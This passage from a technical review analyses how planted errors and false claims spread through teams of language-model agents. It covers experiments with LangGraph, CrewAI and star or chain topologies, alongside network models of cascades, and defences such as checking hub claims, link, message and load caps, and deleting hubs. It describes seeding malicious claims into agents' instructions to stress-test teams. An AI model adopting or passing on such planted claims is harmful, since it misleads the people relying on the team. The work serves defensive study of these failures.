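The growth condition for single contact also determines how quickly agents must recover for failures to die out. If an agent takes d rounds on average to recover, δ is 1/d, and failures die out when d is below 1/(βρ(A)). With β = 0.05, this limit is 10 rounds in the ring of 26 but only 4 in the star, so by this measure hubs leave less time for repairs. In the complete graph the limit is 0.8 rounds, so even recovery in the next round would be too slow.

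Park varied the recovery delay in four network topologies in *Network topology and recovery delay thresholds determine cascading failure vulnerability* (2026). The study simulates sports teams, not AI agents. Players can fail by chance or because a linked player has failed, and they protect themselves partly by imitating more successful players. Park set the delay in advance, at either one time step or longer, so the study doesn't measure how long each topology takes to recover.

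The delay mattered far more than the topology. Failures stayed limited in all four topologies when the delay was one step, but all four networks collapsed when it was two steps. The scale-free network, which has hubs, had the highest average failure rate, at 87%, compared with 83% in the regular network, where every player has the same number of links. But the scale-free network took eight steps to fail completely, while the regular network took five.

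Park's formula and his table of results give contradictory critical delays. The formula gives 1.11 steps for the scale-free network and 1.49 for the regular one, so hubs would leave less time, as in the calculation above. The table gives 2.8 and 1.6, so hubs would leave more time. His vulnerability index, which is 57% higher for the scale-free network, also includes the delay as a multiplier, so a longer delay alone raises the index.

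Park compares the model with the shutdowns of professional sports leagues during the COVID-19 pandemic. The two leagues he classes as scale-free, because they depend on star players, were closed for an average of 114 days, compared with 85.2 days for the three he classes as regular. This 29-day gap is weak evidence that hubs slowed recovery, because the groups are so small and the leagues come from different countries with different outbreaks and public health rules.

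## Experiments with language-model agents

Xie and colleagues found that a planted error reached every agent in five of six frameworks, each of which had only three or four agents. Two of the frameworks were chains, two were stars, and in the other two all agents read one shared conversation. The exception was LangChain, a chain of four agents, where the error reached 89.2% of agents on average, with a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points. These figures imply that the error did not reach every agent in at least about a fifth of the LangChain runs, and that in some runs no more than one agent held it at the end.

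The small teams also make it harder to interpret the comparison between claims planted in the coordinator (the hub) and claims planted in a worker. Claims planted in the coordinator reached every agent, while those planted in a worker reached an average of 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. But one agent in a team of four is 25%, so if the figures count all four agents, at least 61% of the LangGraph runs and 36% of the CrewAI runs ended with no agent holding the claim, not even the worker that started with it.

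Xie and colleagues don't explain this. In LangGraph, a worker produces output only when the coordinator selects it, so some of the seeded workers may never have produced any. Part of the gap between hub and worker seeds may therefore come from which agents produce output rather than how many links they have.

### Fitted spread rates

Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials per topology, each with five agents, five rounds and a random code word. They estimated the spread rate β and the correction rate δ by searching for the values whose predicted curve came closest to the average share of agents repeating the code word. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their topologies.

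| Topology | β | δ | Agents with the code word at the end | ρ(A) | βρ(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, links both ways | 0.67 | 0 | 100% | 2 | 1.34 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Chain with random links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% | 0 to 1.73 | 0 to 1.47 |
| Complete graph | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% | 4 | 1.48 |

A claim should grow when βρ(A) is above δ. Xie and colleagues recommend using the difference βρ(A) − δ as the measure of risk, because it hardly changes with small errors in δ. The ratio βρ(A)/δ is useless when δ is this close to zero. In the star, it requires dividing by zero. In the complete graph, it is 59, but it would be 99 if δ were 0.01 lower and 42 if δ were 0.01 higher, and five rounds of data can't estimate δ that precisely.

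The ratio can rise even when a defence works. In LangGraph, the strict version of the claim-checking defence cut β from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents holding the false claim at the end fell from 80% to 4%. But the fitted δ also fell, from 0.08 to zero, so the ratio rose from 9 to infinity. The difference correctly fell from 0.65 to 0.07. With δ at zero, though, it would stay positive however small β became, so the growth condition could never class such a team as safe.

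The condition also fails in the one-way chain, where ρ(A) is zero but the code word still reached 92% of agents.

The fitted β varies a lot between topologies, although it is meant to describe the agents, not their links. It is 0.92 in the chain, where each agent has one source, and 0.37 in the complete graph, where each has four. At 0.37 each, four sources together would persuade an agent 84% of the time, not far from the 92% for a single source in the chain. Agents may give each source less weight when they have more of them, as some experiments on repeated messages found.

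The fitting method could also have produced this pattern. It starts every agent with the same probability of holding the code word, whether the seed was a hub or a worker. Each fit also estimates two parameters from only four points on a curve.

The model fits less well when the planted text is a malicious false claim tied to the team's task instead of a neutral code word. Its predictions for the share of agents holding the claim were typically off by about 17 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the code word in a star or one-way chain. Knowing that a team is a star is also not enough to predict how far an error will spread. LangGraph and CrewAI were both stars, but the claim ended up in 99.7% of cases in LangGraph (β = 0.47) and 42% in CrewAI (β = 0.22). Xie and colleagues attribute this difference to how the frameworks coordinate agents and route their messages.

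### Checking only what hubs send

All versions of the defence block claims that contradict facts already confirmed, but they handle uncertain claims differently. The fastest version lets them through with a warning, and the strict version verifies them all. The balanced version concentrates on hubs, verifying uncertain claims only when they come from agents that combine, summarise or decide.

| Uncertain claims verified | Runs with a clean final result | Same, LangGraph only | Tokens per successful run |
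|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 76% | 21,227 |
| Only those from hubs | 93% | 86% | 30,844 |
| All | 94% | 85% | 57,610 |

Verifying only the hubs' claims gave almost the same protection as verifying every claim and used about half the tokens. In LangGraph, the only one of the three tested frameworks with a star-shaped network, also verifying the workers' claims did not measurably help.

However, most of the protection came from blocking contradictions, which doesn't depend on hubs. In LangGraph, hub checks raised the share of clean results from 58% to 86% for one of the three kinds of planted message but hardly changed it for the other two.

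### Do more links spread errors or correct them?

According to Niu and colleagues, *NetSafe* (Miao Yu and colleagues, 2024) reported that topology affects how vulnerable agent teams are to several kinds of attack. In 2025, Jen-Tse Huang and colleagues studied teams that contain faulty agents. Two later experiments gave conflicting results on whether extra links make a team more or less fragile.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a planted error did more damage when agents had more links. Six agents running on GPT-3.5 answered general-knowledge questions in a fixed order, each reading only agents that came before it. In the densest graph, every agent read all the earlier ones. The researchers removed links at random until only a chain remained. For 500 questions that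 the team of agents had answered correctly, the researchers made one agent give a wrong answer and checked whether the team's final answer became wrong too. The planted error's effect on the final answer was up to 19% smaller in the chain than in the densest graph.

This figure understates the difference, because the measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. Each effect counts for 0.45 of its full value in the densest graph, where every agent has five links, and for at least 0.71 in the chain, where no agent has more than two. A score 19% lower in the chain therefore means that the final answer changed at least 1.9 times as often in the densest graph.

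In both graphs, an error can reach only the agents later in the order, and it can reach all of them. But in the chain, every agent along the way has to pass it on. If each agent passes an error on half the time, an error from the first agent reaches the sixth only 3% of the time in the chain. In the densest graph, the sixth agent reads the first agent's output directly, so the chance is at least 50%.

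Links between agents also spread correct answers. For 500 questions that the team had got wrong, Shen and colleagues gave one agent the right answer. The effect on the final answer was 10.5% larger in the densest graph than in the chain. Each of the two tests could detect a change in only one direction, because the researchers chose questions by whether the team had already answered them correctly. Without this selection, accuracy was highest at intermediate densities.

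In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links across 30 random graphs. They used 10 to 20 agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, which discussed a question for three rounds and then took a majority vote. In each round, every agent had a probability p of giving a random answer. They defined resilience as the average accuracy as p goes from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy at p = 0. A single agent whose accuracy falls in a straight line to zero would score 0.5.

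Adding links had a small and inconsistent effect in the later results. On random graphs with prompts tuned by two other methods, increasing the links per agent from one to three raised resilience in 12 of 18 comparisons, and the average gain across all 18 was 0.024. Doubling the number of agents from 10 to 20, with the same number of links per agent, raised resilience by an average of 0.059.

The difference between the failures may explain part of the disagreement. Random answers rarely match. Suppose 20 agents choose among ten options, and eight know the answer while the other 12 answer at random. The random answers average 1.2 per option, so the right option gets about nine votes and nearly always wins, even if the agents aren't linked. This would also explain why adding agents helped more than adding links. In the GPT-3.5 tests, however, the planted error is always the same answer, and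 the agent giving it doesn't recover.

But the kind of failure alone can't explain the disagreement. Under the single-contact rule, extra links would also increase errors when failures are random. If each source is wrong a fifth of the time and each wrong message has a 10% chance of persuading an agent, the agent adopts an error in about 4% of rounds with two sources and 10% with five. And if agents followed the majority of their sources, the chain should have been the most fragile graph in the GPT-3.5 tests, because an agent with only one source has no others to outvote a wrong one.

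Agents would produce both results only if they accepted a specific wrong answer from a single source fairly often but mostly ignored random ones. This is plausible, since a random answer probably comes without a convincing argument. However, the two experiments also used different models, team sizes and ways of exchanging messages. A fair test would expose the same agents in the same graphs to both kinds of failure.

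Zhou and colleagues also compared a centralised team with a hierarchical one that had the same prompts and the same number of agents and links. The hierarchical team was more resilient. The researchers then trained a model to design resilient topologies. For ten agents and ten links, it produced a graph in which every agent had the same number of links. Both results suggest that hubs are a weakness even when failures are random, but each is a single example.

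### More links under a fixed rule

The grok-4.3 test by Niu and colleagues removed most of these differences. Six agents answered the same 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers, on all three graphs. The first results column shows how many neighbours adopted the false answer directly from the seed. The second shows how many agents other than the seed adopted it by the end, for the 12 questions the researchers followed that far.

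| Links per agent | Adopted directly from the seed | Adopted by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1.67 |
| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | 1.67 |

A third of the seed's neighbours adopted the false answer in each graph. The agents always followed the reliability ratings they saw, so the test can't show how gullible they are, but we can work out the averages in the table without running a model. Every false report was rated 0.80. Two agents had private sources rated lower, at 0.74 and 0.78, so they adopted the false answer when they received it. One had a source rated exactly 0.80 and answered that it was unsure. The other three kept the right answer.

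Suppose the two agents with the lowest ratings are next to each other in the ring, and each of the six agents is the seed equally often. If the seed is one of the two, only the other adopts the false answer. If the seed is beside the pair, both adopt it, because the nearer one passes it to the other. If the seed is farther away, nobody adopts it. The average number of adopters is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0)/6 = 1, as in the table. In the complete graph, the seed reaches both agents directly, so the average is (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6, or 1.67.

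Going from four links to five did not change the final number because, by the same calculation, four links were already enough for the answer to reach every agent that would adopt it.

### Stars and small groups

Lu and colleagues tested more models and larger teams, running 22 models from ten vendors, mostly in teams of 8, 16 or 24 agents, with a few runs using teams of 50 and 100. The agents spent eight rounds discussing a proposed convention that everyone should state a confidence level and number their arguments in technical discussions. Some agents started out in favour. An agent counted as having adopted the convention if its support ended above 50 on a scale of 0 to 100.

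The agents met in pairs, groups of three, groups of five or a star. In the star, one agent joined every discussion, and the others were split into groups of about four that each talked with it. The researchers scored each arrangement on how equally the members of a group took part in discussions overall, with 1 meaning complete equality.

This score couldn't have differed much between models, because it depends only on which agents are in which groups, and the researchers decided that. They still present the similarity as a major finding. The score declines in larger stars because the hub joins more discussions per round, two with 8 agents and 25 with 100, while every other agent always joins one.

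How many agents adopted the writing convention depended on the model. Under identical conditions, almost none did with GLM-5, while nearly all did with GPT-5.4. These results may not carry over to false claims, because adopting a writing convention isn't a failure and the agents had no correct answer to defend.

The 100 agents in the same paper's 1,040 simulations followed fixed rules and were not language models. When 5% of agents started with a convention, it spread to 91% of agents that met in pairs, but to only 1.6% in groups of three and 0.3% in groups of five. When 15% started with it, it spread to 97% of agents in groups of three.

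Lu and colleagues attribute these differences to topology, but they also changed the rule for adopting a convention. In pairs, each contact with an adopter had a 5% chance of passing the convention on, while in groups an agent could adopt it only if a majority had already done so. The simulations therefore compare spread through single contacts with spread under a threshold rule. They also didn't include a star network, so they provide no evidence about hubs.

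### Wrong information for one agent or for all

An error that all agents receive at once can do much more damage than one that has to spread. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team: a sequence, parallel voting, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents. The researchers put wrong information into either one agent's input or the input all agents shared.

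Averaged over the six teams, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received the wrong information and by 16 to 27 points when all did, depending on the model. In these tests, common-cause failures, where the wrong information was in a shared input, were therefore several times as damaging as failures that started with one agent, partly because a shared input leaves no agent with only the correct version. If all the agents in a team read the same document, checking it may do more good than removing links between agents.

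The topology still affected how much shared errors reduced accuracy. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop. Better models weren't necessarily more robust. The largest model had the highest accuracy in every team before the errors, but it lost 21 to 33 percentage points when all its agents received them.

Xie and colleagues found that a single planted error usually reaches the whole team, while Yu and colleagues found that a single wrong agent causes only small losses in accuracy. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Xie and colleagues planted their error in an agent's instructions, which models learn to follow, and counted how many agents used it. Yu and colleagues measured whether the final answer was right. A team can repeat a false claim and still get the answer right, and a question it would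 have got wrong anyway can't lower its accuracy.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage from measurements of single agents. They measured how strongly errors in each agent's input changed its output, then combined these responses along the links. Because this method adds up the effects of every path that messages take during a run, it works even when links run only one way, unlike the growth condition.

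The new method's predictions ranked the test conditions well, with an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured damage. A method that predicted the final error directly from the first one, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. However, the new method was hardly better at predicting the size of the errors, with an average miss of 0.23 compared with 0.25 for the direct method.

### Large cascades and recovery in small teams

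Experiments with teams this small can't show much about the tail of the cascade-size distribution. With four agents there are only four possible cascade sizes, too few to distinguish a power law from a distribution with two peaks. Each fitted curve is also based on only 20 independent trials, so an outcome that never occurs in them could still have a probability of 14%.

Shen and colleagues used many more questions, 500 for each kind of intervention. But they recorded whether the final answer changed, not how many agents adopted the error, so their data don't show cascade sizes either. Even small experiments would be more informative if researchers published the result of every run. With LangChain, for example, some errors stopped almost immediately, but readers can't tell that from the average of 89.2%.

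None of the experiments above placed live agents in a small-world or scale-free network, and most of the teams were too small to form one. In a team of six, no agent can have more than five links. In a Barabási–Albert network of 24 agents where each new agent adds two links, the biggest hub would have only about ten links. Banerjee and Moghaddas came closer to testing a small-world network by placing 30 live agents in a clustered ring and a nearly random network. To study networks with large hubs, Baumann and Starnini, like Passaro and colleagues, used simulations based on measured responses of language models.

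One reason to simulate agents from their measured responses is that it avoids most of the tokens needed to run the agents themselves. The 420 decisions in the grok-4.3 test took about 427,000 tokens, or roughly 1,000 per decision. At that rate, one run with 1,000 agents and ten rounds would take about 10 million tokens, and 1,000 runs would take 10 billion. However, simulating this way assumes that agents in a long conversation respond as they did when tested one question at a time.

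None of these experiments measured recovery time, and several could not have, given their design. In the grok-4.3 test, each agent made only one decision, so it couldn't correct itself later. In the tests of random failure, every failure was set to last one round, and the vote came after the third round. In the GPT-3.5 tests, the altered agent had no chance to recover.

Yu and colleagues tested repairs by disabling the role instructions of selected agents, which lowered accuracy to about 17%, and then restoring one agent's instructions. When they used their method to choose that agent, accuracy returned to about 31%, compared with 32% in healthy teams. This suggests that repairing the right agent can be enough to restore nearly all the lost accuracy, but they did not measure how long recovery took.

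The fitted values of δ give an idea of how long a proper recovery test might need to be. In the complete graph δ was 0.025, so an agent would keep the code word for 40 rounds on average. Even if no agent picked it up again, it would take about 118 rounds for 95% of the agents to drop it, but the trials lasted only five. Agents would probably drop a false claim sooner than a meaningless code word if they had evidence against it, but five rounds could still be too short to observe the recovery.

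## What can be capped at a hub and what each cap does

Checking a hub's claims, as Xie and colleagues did, leaves its links, its messages and its workload as they were. A hub cap limits one of these three. For a coordinator with 25 workers, the caps could look like this:

- A link cap allows the coordinator to deal with at most nine other agents, so new coordinators have to take over most of its workers.
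- A message cap lets it keep all 25 workers but send only five messages a round.
- A load cap lets it turn away requests once it has as many as it can handle.

Lowering a hub's holding capacity and removing the hub are easy to confuse with capping it. Lower holding capacity makes the hub fail under a smaller load, whereas a load cap is meant to keep it from failing. Removal takes away the hub's links, messages and capacity together, and its work may move to agents that have no room for it. Much of the simulation evidence on hubs is about removal, so it is weaker evidence about caps than it may seem.

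### Splitting one coordinator into five

Suppose we replace the coordinator with five coordinators, each with five workers. How much this slows a false claim that spreads by single contact depends on how we link the coordinators.

We can find the spectral radius ρ(A) as before, by looking for values such that each agent's neighbours add up to ρ(A) times its own value. Let every worker have the value 1. Its only neighbour is its coordinator, so the coordinator's value must be ρ(A). A coordinator's neighbours are its five workers, which add up to 5, and c other coordinators, which add up to cρ(A). Together they must equal ρ(A) times the coordinator's own value, so

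ρ(A)² = 5 + cρ(A)

If each of the five coordinators is linked to the other four, c is 4 and the solution is 5, the same as for the original star. If they form a ring, c is 2 and the solution is 1 + √6, or about 3.45. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the growth factor in the ring is 1 − 0.3 + 0.05 × 3.45 = 0.872, and the decay time is 1/|ln 0.872|, or 7.3 rounds.

A third option is to put a sixth coordinator above the five, with no other links among the coordinators. The same method gives ρ(A) = √10, or about 3.16. The last column of the table gives the peak expected number of agents holding the claim, according to the linear equation, if the claim starts at a coordinator.

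| Arrangement | Most links | ρ(A) | Decay time in rounds | Peak number of holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinator | 25 | 5 | 19.5 | 2.39 |
| Five, all linked | 9 | 5 | 19.5 | 1.25 |
| Five in a ring | 7 | 3.45 | 7.3 | 1.05 |
| Five under a sixth | 6 | 3.16 | 6.5 | 1.00 |

Splitting the hub into five coordinators that are all linked to one another cuts the largest number of links held by any agent from 25 to 9. The peak is about half as high, because a coordinator that accepts a false claim has only nine neighbours to pass it to. The decay time is unchanged, because the claim can circulate among the coordinators instead of through a single hub. Looking only at the largest number of links could therefore overstate how much safer the network has become.

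A link cap must be tight to guarantee that the claim dies out. The spectral radius can't exceed the largest number of links any agent has, so with these values of β and δ, a claim must die out in a network of any size if no agent has more than five links. This guarantee would matter most in large scale-free networks, where growing hubs push the epidemic threshold towards zero. A cap of k links per agent keeps the threshold at 1/k or higher.

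Splitting the coordinator doesn't help if all five new coordinators read the same outdated notice.

### Limiting messages

A message cap leaves the links in place and reduces how often the hub uses them. Suppose the coordinator of the original star can send only five messages a round and takes turns among its 25 workers. Each worker then receives a message from it every fifth round on average, so the chance that a worker adopts the coordinator's claim in a given round falls from 5% to 1%. The workers still send messages to the coordinator every round.

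In this star, βρ(A) falls from 0.25 to √(25 × 0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.11, and the decay time falls from 19.5 rounds to 4.8. This is the same decay time as in five separate teams of five workers whose coordinators never communicate.

A cap on messages per round limits the total damage only if the coordinator drops the claim fairly soon. If it holds the claim for 3.3 rounds on average, as with δ = 0.3, it persuades about one worker directly. If it holds the claim for 40 rounds, as the fitted correction rate for the complete graph would imply, it persuades about seven. If it never drops the claim, the cap only delays the spread.

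Niu and colleagues proved a general result about caps on the total. Suppose each agent that spreads a claim can cause only b exposures before someone corrects it, divided equally among its outgoing links. Let q be the share of exposures that turn the reader into another spreader. Then

R = qb

for every topology in which each agent has at least one outgoing link. A star, a ring and a complete graph all have the same threshold, and the claim can grow only if qb is above 1.

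A spreader causes b exposures in total whether it has one link or 25, because with 25 links it causes only b/25 on each. Each exposure produces q new spreaders on average. Early in an outbreak, when few messages go to agents that already have the claim, each generation of spreaders is therefore qb times as large as the last, whoever is linked to whom. The formal proof also uses this fixed total. Dividing each sender's column in the matrix of links by its number of outgoing links makes every column add up to 1, so the spectral radius of the matrix is always 1.

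If some agents send nothing, R can only be lower, so the budget still gives an upper limit. The budget also has to count readers, because a single post in a chat that 25 workers read causes up to 25 exposures. A limit on the number of posts would not have the effect the theorem describes.

Niu and colleagues compared a fixed budget with fixed exposure per link in 21,000 simulated outbreaks. They used 32 agents, gave each between 8 and 30 links, and again counted an outbreak when at least seven agents spread the claim. In the runs with q = 2/3, the results were as follows:

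| Limit | Links per agent | R | Probability of an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 exposures per link | 16 to 30 | 1.28 to 2.40 | 0.266 to 0.584 |
| 1.8 exposures per sender | 8 to 30 | 1.20 | 0.158 to 0.282 |

The budget did not prevent outbreaks, because R was still above 1. With q = 2/3, R would fall below 1 only if the budget were below 1.5 exposures per sender. The two conditions also differ in how much agents send. At 15 links, the fixed rate of 0.12 exposures per link adds up to 1.8, which equals the budget, so the budget reduces exposure only when agents have more than 15 links. With eight links, it would allow almost twice as much exposure as the fixed rate.

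Under the budget, the number of links still affected the probability of an outbreak, even though R stayed the same. One likely reason is that repeated messages to the same reader are partly wasted. A spreader with eight links reaches about 1.5 different neighbours before someone corrects it, compared with about 1.7 for a spreader with 30 links.

All agents in these simulations had the same number of links, so the networks had no hubs. The theorem covers networks with hubs, but the simulations didn't test how well it predicts outbreaks in them. The simulations also didn't use language models.

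The theorem also assumes that all agents are equally easy to persuade. If they aren't, hubs matter again. In a star where the coordinator's share is q₁ and each worker's is q₂, R becomes b√(q₁q₂). With b = 1.8 and both shares at 2/3, R is 1.2. Halving only the coordinator's share lowers R to 0.85, and halving every worker's share instead, for all 25 workers, has the same effect. Under a message budget, making the hub more sceptical therefore helps stop early growth as much as making all the workers more sceptical.

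### Refusing work

A load cap is meant to prevent failures from overload. In the earlier example, the three surviving coordinators could each handle 75 requests a second, and they failed because each received 80. If each accepts 75 and refuses the rest, together they answer 225 requests a second and turn away 15, or about 6%.

The cap also works when a failed agent's work moves only to its neighbours. In the ring of ten coordinators, one failure sent 30 extra requests a second to each neighbour and eventually brought down all ten. If each neighbour accepts only the 15 it has room for, the other nine coordinators keep running and answer 570 of the 600 requests.

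Lowering the load an agent can carry before it fails has the opposite effect to capping the load it accepts, though both may involve the same number in a configuration file. Suppose ten coordinators each carry 60 requests a second. One fails and the other nine share its work equally, so each now receives about 67. If their capacity has been lowered to 65, all nine fail. If they instead refuse anything above 65, they keep running and together turn away 15 requests a second.

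Refusing must also take much less work than answering. Suppose a refusal takes a tenth of the work of an answer, and each coordinator can answer 75 requests a second if it refuses none. If 80 arrive each second, it can answer about 74. If callers retry and arrivals rise to 160, it can answer only about 66, because it spends more of its time refusing.

We have little direct evidence about load caps at hubs. In the HiveMind test, the program that controlled traffic to a shared service also retried refused requests, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from limiting the load. In the sandpile models, hubs can act as reservoirs, but nodes accept every grain they receive, so these models don't test load caps. Goh and colleagues gave every node the same small capacity, which is closer to lowering holding capacity than to capping load.

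In *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System*, Heidari (2026) simulated a cap on the load that each failure passes to a neighbour. The nodes were 500 power projects waiting to connect to the American grid. When one project withdraws, others have to pay more for shared upgrades, and some withdraw too. With ten links per project and an initial loss of 10%, a total of 15.3% of projects failed without a cap and 12.3% with the strictest cap.

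This understates the effect, because both figures include the initial loss and a few projects that fail even without it. After subtracting the projects that fail anyway, Heidari found that total failures fell from 1.38 to 1.08 times the initial loss, so the cap prevented most of the further spread.

However, the strictest cap was lower than every uncapped transfer, so it made all transfers smaller. The excess cost disappeared from the model instead of falling on another project. In an agent network, someone still has to do the refused work or go without it. Heidari's main simulations also used a random graph without large hubs.

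### Shutting down other agents to save the hubs

Another way to reduce a hub's load is to stop some of the agents that create it. Motter simulated this in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, using the shortest-path model he had developed with Lai.

One study tested scale-free networks of 5,000 nodes, in which each node had a capacity 50% above its normal load. Without a defence, removing the five most heavily loaded nodes left only about 6% of the nodes in the largest connected group. Shutting down a suitable number of lightly loaded nodes immediately after the attack raised this to about 60%. Shutting down the nodes with the fewest links or the longest paths to others worked almost as well.

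Shutting down lightly loaded nodes works because they create more traffic than they carry for others. Shutting down 30% of the nodes also removes about half of the pairs, which reduces total traffic. But shutting down too many nodes does more damage than the cascade would have done. Motter also tried cutting links whose load had risen sharply, which raised the surviving share about sixfold, compared with about tenfold for shutting down nodes.

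Motter calls the defence costless because it requires no new nodes or links, but the agents it shuts down would lose their service. The defence also depends on someone who can see the whole network and act before the first overloaded node fails. For AI agents, the closest equivalent would be to pause low-priority agents when a hub fails, before their requests overload the remaining hubs.

### Where to put spare capacity

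Instead of limiting load, we can raise the holding capacity of the agents most likely to need it. Irsoy and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed amount of spare capacity when a failed node's load moves to its neighbours.

Earlier work proves that equal spare capacity for every node is best against random failures if all surviving nodes share the extra load. When load moves only to neighbours, a suggested starting point for setting each node's spare capacity is its local risk. To calculate a node's local risk, we divide each neighbour's load by that neighbour's number of links, then add up the results.

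The earlier hub, for example, carries 600 requests a second and has 20 neighbours, each with a load of 20 and four links. The hub could receive 20/4 = 5 requests a second from each neighbour, so its local risk is 100. A neighbour could receive 30 from the hub and 5 from each of three other agents like itself, so its local risk is 45. Allocating spare capacity in proportion to local risk would give the hub about twice as much as each neighbour. Allocating it in proportion to load would give the hub 30 times as much and leave the neighbours unprotected if the hub failed.

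Irsoy and colleagues compared four simple rules with TANGCO, a neural network that they trained on simulated cascades. They also tested a tuned local-risk rule, which raises each local risk to a power chosen for the network. Total spare capacity was 75% of total load. The table shows the share of nodes that survived, averaged over initial random failures of up to half the network. A network that lost only the initially failed nodes would score 0.75.

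| Network | Best simple rule | Tuned local risk | TANGCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 0.362 | 0.372 | 0.374 |
| Power-law network | 0.303 | 0.348 | 0.355 |
| Airline routes | 0.076 | 0.265 | 0.262 |
| Internet (Oregon data) | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.319 |
| Western US power grid | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

The placement of spare capacity made little difference in the random graph, where nodes have similar numbers of links, and much more in networks with hubs. In the airline network, redistributing the same spare capacity more than tripled the score. But giving hubs too much capacity can be a mistake. In the Internet network, where one node has 2,312 links, the basic local-risk rule performed badly because it concentrated capacity on a few highly connected nodes.

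On the power grid, a version of TANGCO trained beforehand on artificial networks did better than the one in the table, but it scored only 0.042. The grid would still need a load cap with any of these placements. Irsoy and colleagues tested only random initial failures, so their results don't show which placement would be best if an attacker targeted the hubs.

### Deleting hubs

Cachero simulated removing the best-connected tenth of agents, and all their links, from Barabási–Albert networks of 2,000 agents with an average of four links per agent. The agents followed Watts's rule with threshold φ.

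| φ | Average cascade with hubs | Average cascade after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90.0% | 42.6% |
| 0.20 | 33.3% | 40.1% |
| 0.22 | 0.86% | 23.1% |
| Above 0.25 | Small | Below 0.5% |

At φ = 0.22, none of 1,000 seeds brought down more than 10% of the network before the deletion, but 377 did afterwards. Most of the others caused almost no further failures, so few runs were close to the average of 23.1%.

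Deletion backfires here because it removes stable hubs and makes many other agents less stable. At φ = 0.22, an agent with five links fails only after two of its neighbours fail. If deleting a hub leaves it with four links, one failed neighbour is enough. The surviving agents lost about 42% of their links on average. Cachero calculates that Watts's B, the average number of newly exposed agents per exposed agent, rose from 0.85 to about 1.2.

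At φ = 0.10, agents with up to ten links already fail after one neighbour does. Deletion makes few additional agents vulnerable and removes many of the links that spread failure, so cascades get smaller. Cachero says deletion reduces cascades at every φ up to 0.20, but his results show an increase at 0.20.

A smaller test compared deleting the hubs with changing only their thresholds. Cascades averaged 18.7% after deletion, versus the earlier figure of 96.5% when hubs kept their links but failed as soon as one neighbour did. Raising the hubs' threshold to 0.50 made no real difference because the hubs already blocked nearly every cascade.

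Cachero's conclusion that the hubs' resistance protects the network is well supported, but his conclusion that weakened hubs don't amplify cascades isn't. The two ways he weakened the hubs had to give nearly the same result, because under both, each hub failed after a single neighbour did. Comparing weakened hubs with deleted ones is more informative. Deleting a hub also removes its resistance, but cascades were far smaller than when a weakened hub kept its links. A hub that fails easily is therefore worse than no hub, because it passes the failure on to all its neighbours.

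The increase seems to depend on large hubs. Deleting the best-connected tenth of the agents made cascades only slightly worse in random graphs and small-world networks with the same average number of links. In five real networks, including Enron's email, the same deletion raised the largest average cascade at any φ from below 0.1% to between about 1% and 6%. This increase was much smaller than in the Barabási–Albert networks.

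Cachero's work is a preprint by one independent researcher, but his code is public, and Watts's formula also gives B = 0.85 for the original network. The simulated agents all followed a fixed rule, and the Barabási–Albert networks had few triangles, unlike Moltbook. We can therefore have some confidence in the basic mechanism, but less in the exact size of the effect.

The same simulations suggest that deletion protects strongly against failures that pass by single contact, although Cachero doesn't present them this way. To measure how many links a network needs to stay connected, he kept each link with probability p. A large connected group appeared when p was above 0.174 in the original network and above 0.776 after deletion. He treats this as a loss of robustness, because the remaining network breaks up after losing a smaller share of its links.

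But the same calculation also applies to a false claim that crosses each link with probability p, if agents never adopt it again after a correction. Such a claim could spread widely in the original network if p were above about 17%. With the hubs deleted, p would have to be above about 78%. Deleting the hubs therefore makes this kind of spread much harder, although it makes threshold cascades much easier at φ = 0.22.

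### When a link cap could backfire

A link cap differs from deletion because smaller agents take over the hub's links. It can still have the same weakness as deletion if these agents end up with too few links each.

Suppose a hub has 60 links and φ is 0.22. The hub fails only after 14 of its neighbours have failed. If we replace it with fifteen agents of four links each, each agent fails after one neighbour does and exposes its other three neighbours. Failures can therefore spread more easily through the same 60 links.

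We estimate that splitting fewer than one agent in 200 into four-link agents would make global cascades possible in Cachero's network, if the new agents are linked at random. The network has 2,000 agents and 8,000 link ends, and B would have to rise from 0.85 to 1. Each new four-link agent adds 4 × 3 = 12 to a sum that is divided by 8,000, which raises B by 0.0015. Raising B by 0.15 therefore takes 100 new agents with 400 link ends between them, about as many as the nine best-connected agents hold.

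The fifteen agents would be safer if they also formed a ring among themselves, because each would then have six links and would fail only if at least two of its neighbours failed. In general, a cap avoids this weakness if it leaves every agent with more than 1/φ links, which means at least five when φ = 0.22.

When a claim can spread through a single contact, fewer links make it easier to contain. With β = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, five links per agent is the highest cap that guarantees the claim dies out. Giving every agent exactly five links would satisfy both conditions. If β were 0.1, the highest such cap would be two links, and no cap could satisfy both.

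The split into five coordinators shows the same conflict on a smaller scale. At φ = 0.22, the original coordinator fails only after six workers have failed. In the ring, each coordinator has seven links and fails once two of its neighbours have failed. Two failed workers in the same team therefore cause their coordinator and its other three workers to fail, whereas in the star they would cause no further failures.

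The ring still limits how far failure spreads. Suppose two workers fail in each of two teams, and both coordinators fail as a result. If all five coordinators are linked, each of the other three now has two failed neighbours out of nine, or 22.2%, and the whole network fails. In the ring, the failure stops after 12 of the 30 agents if the two coordinators are neighbours, and after 18 if they aren't.

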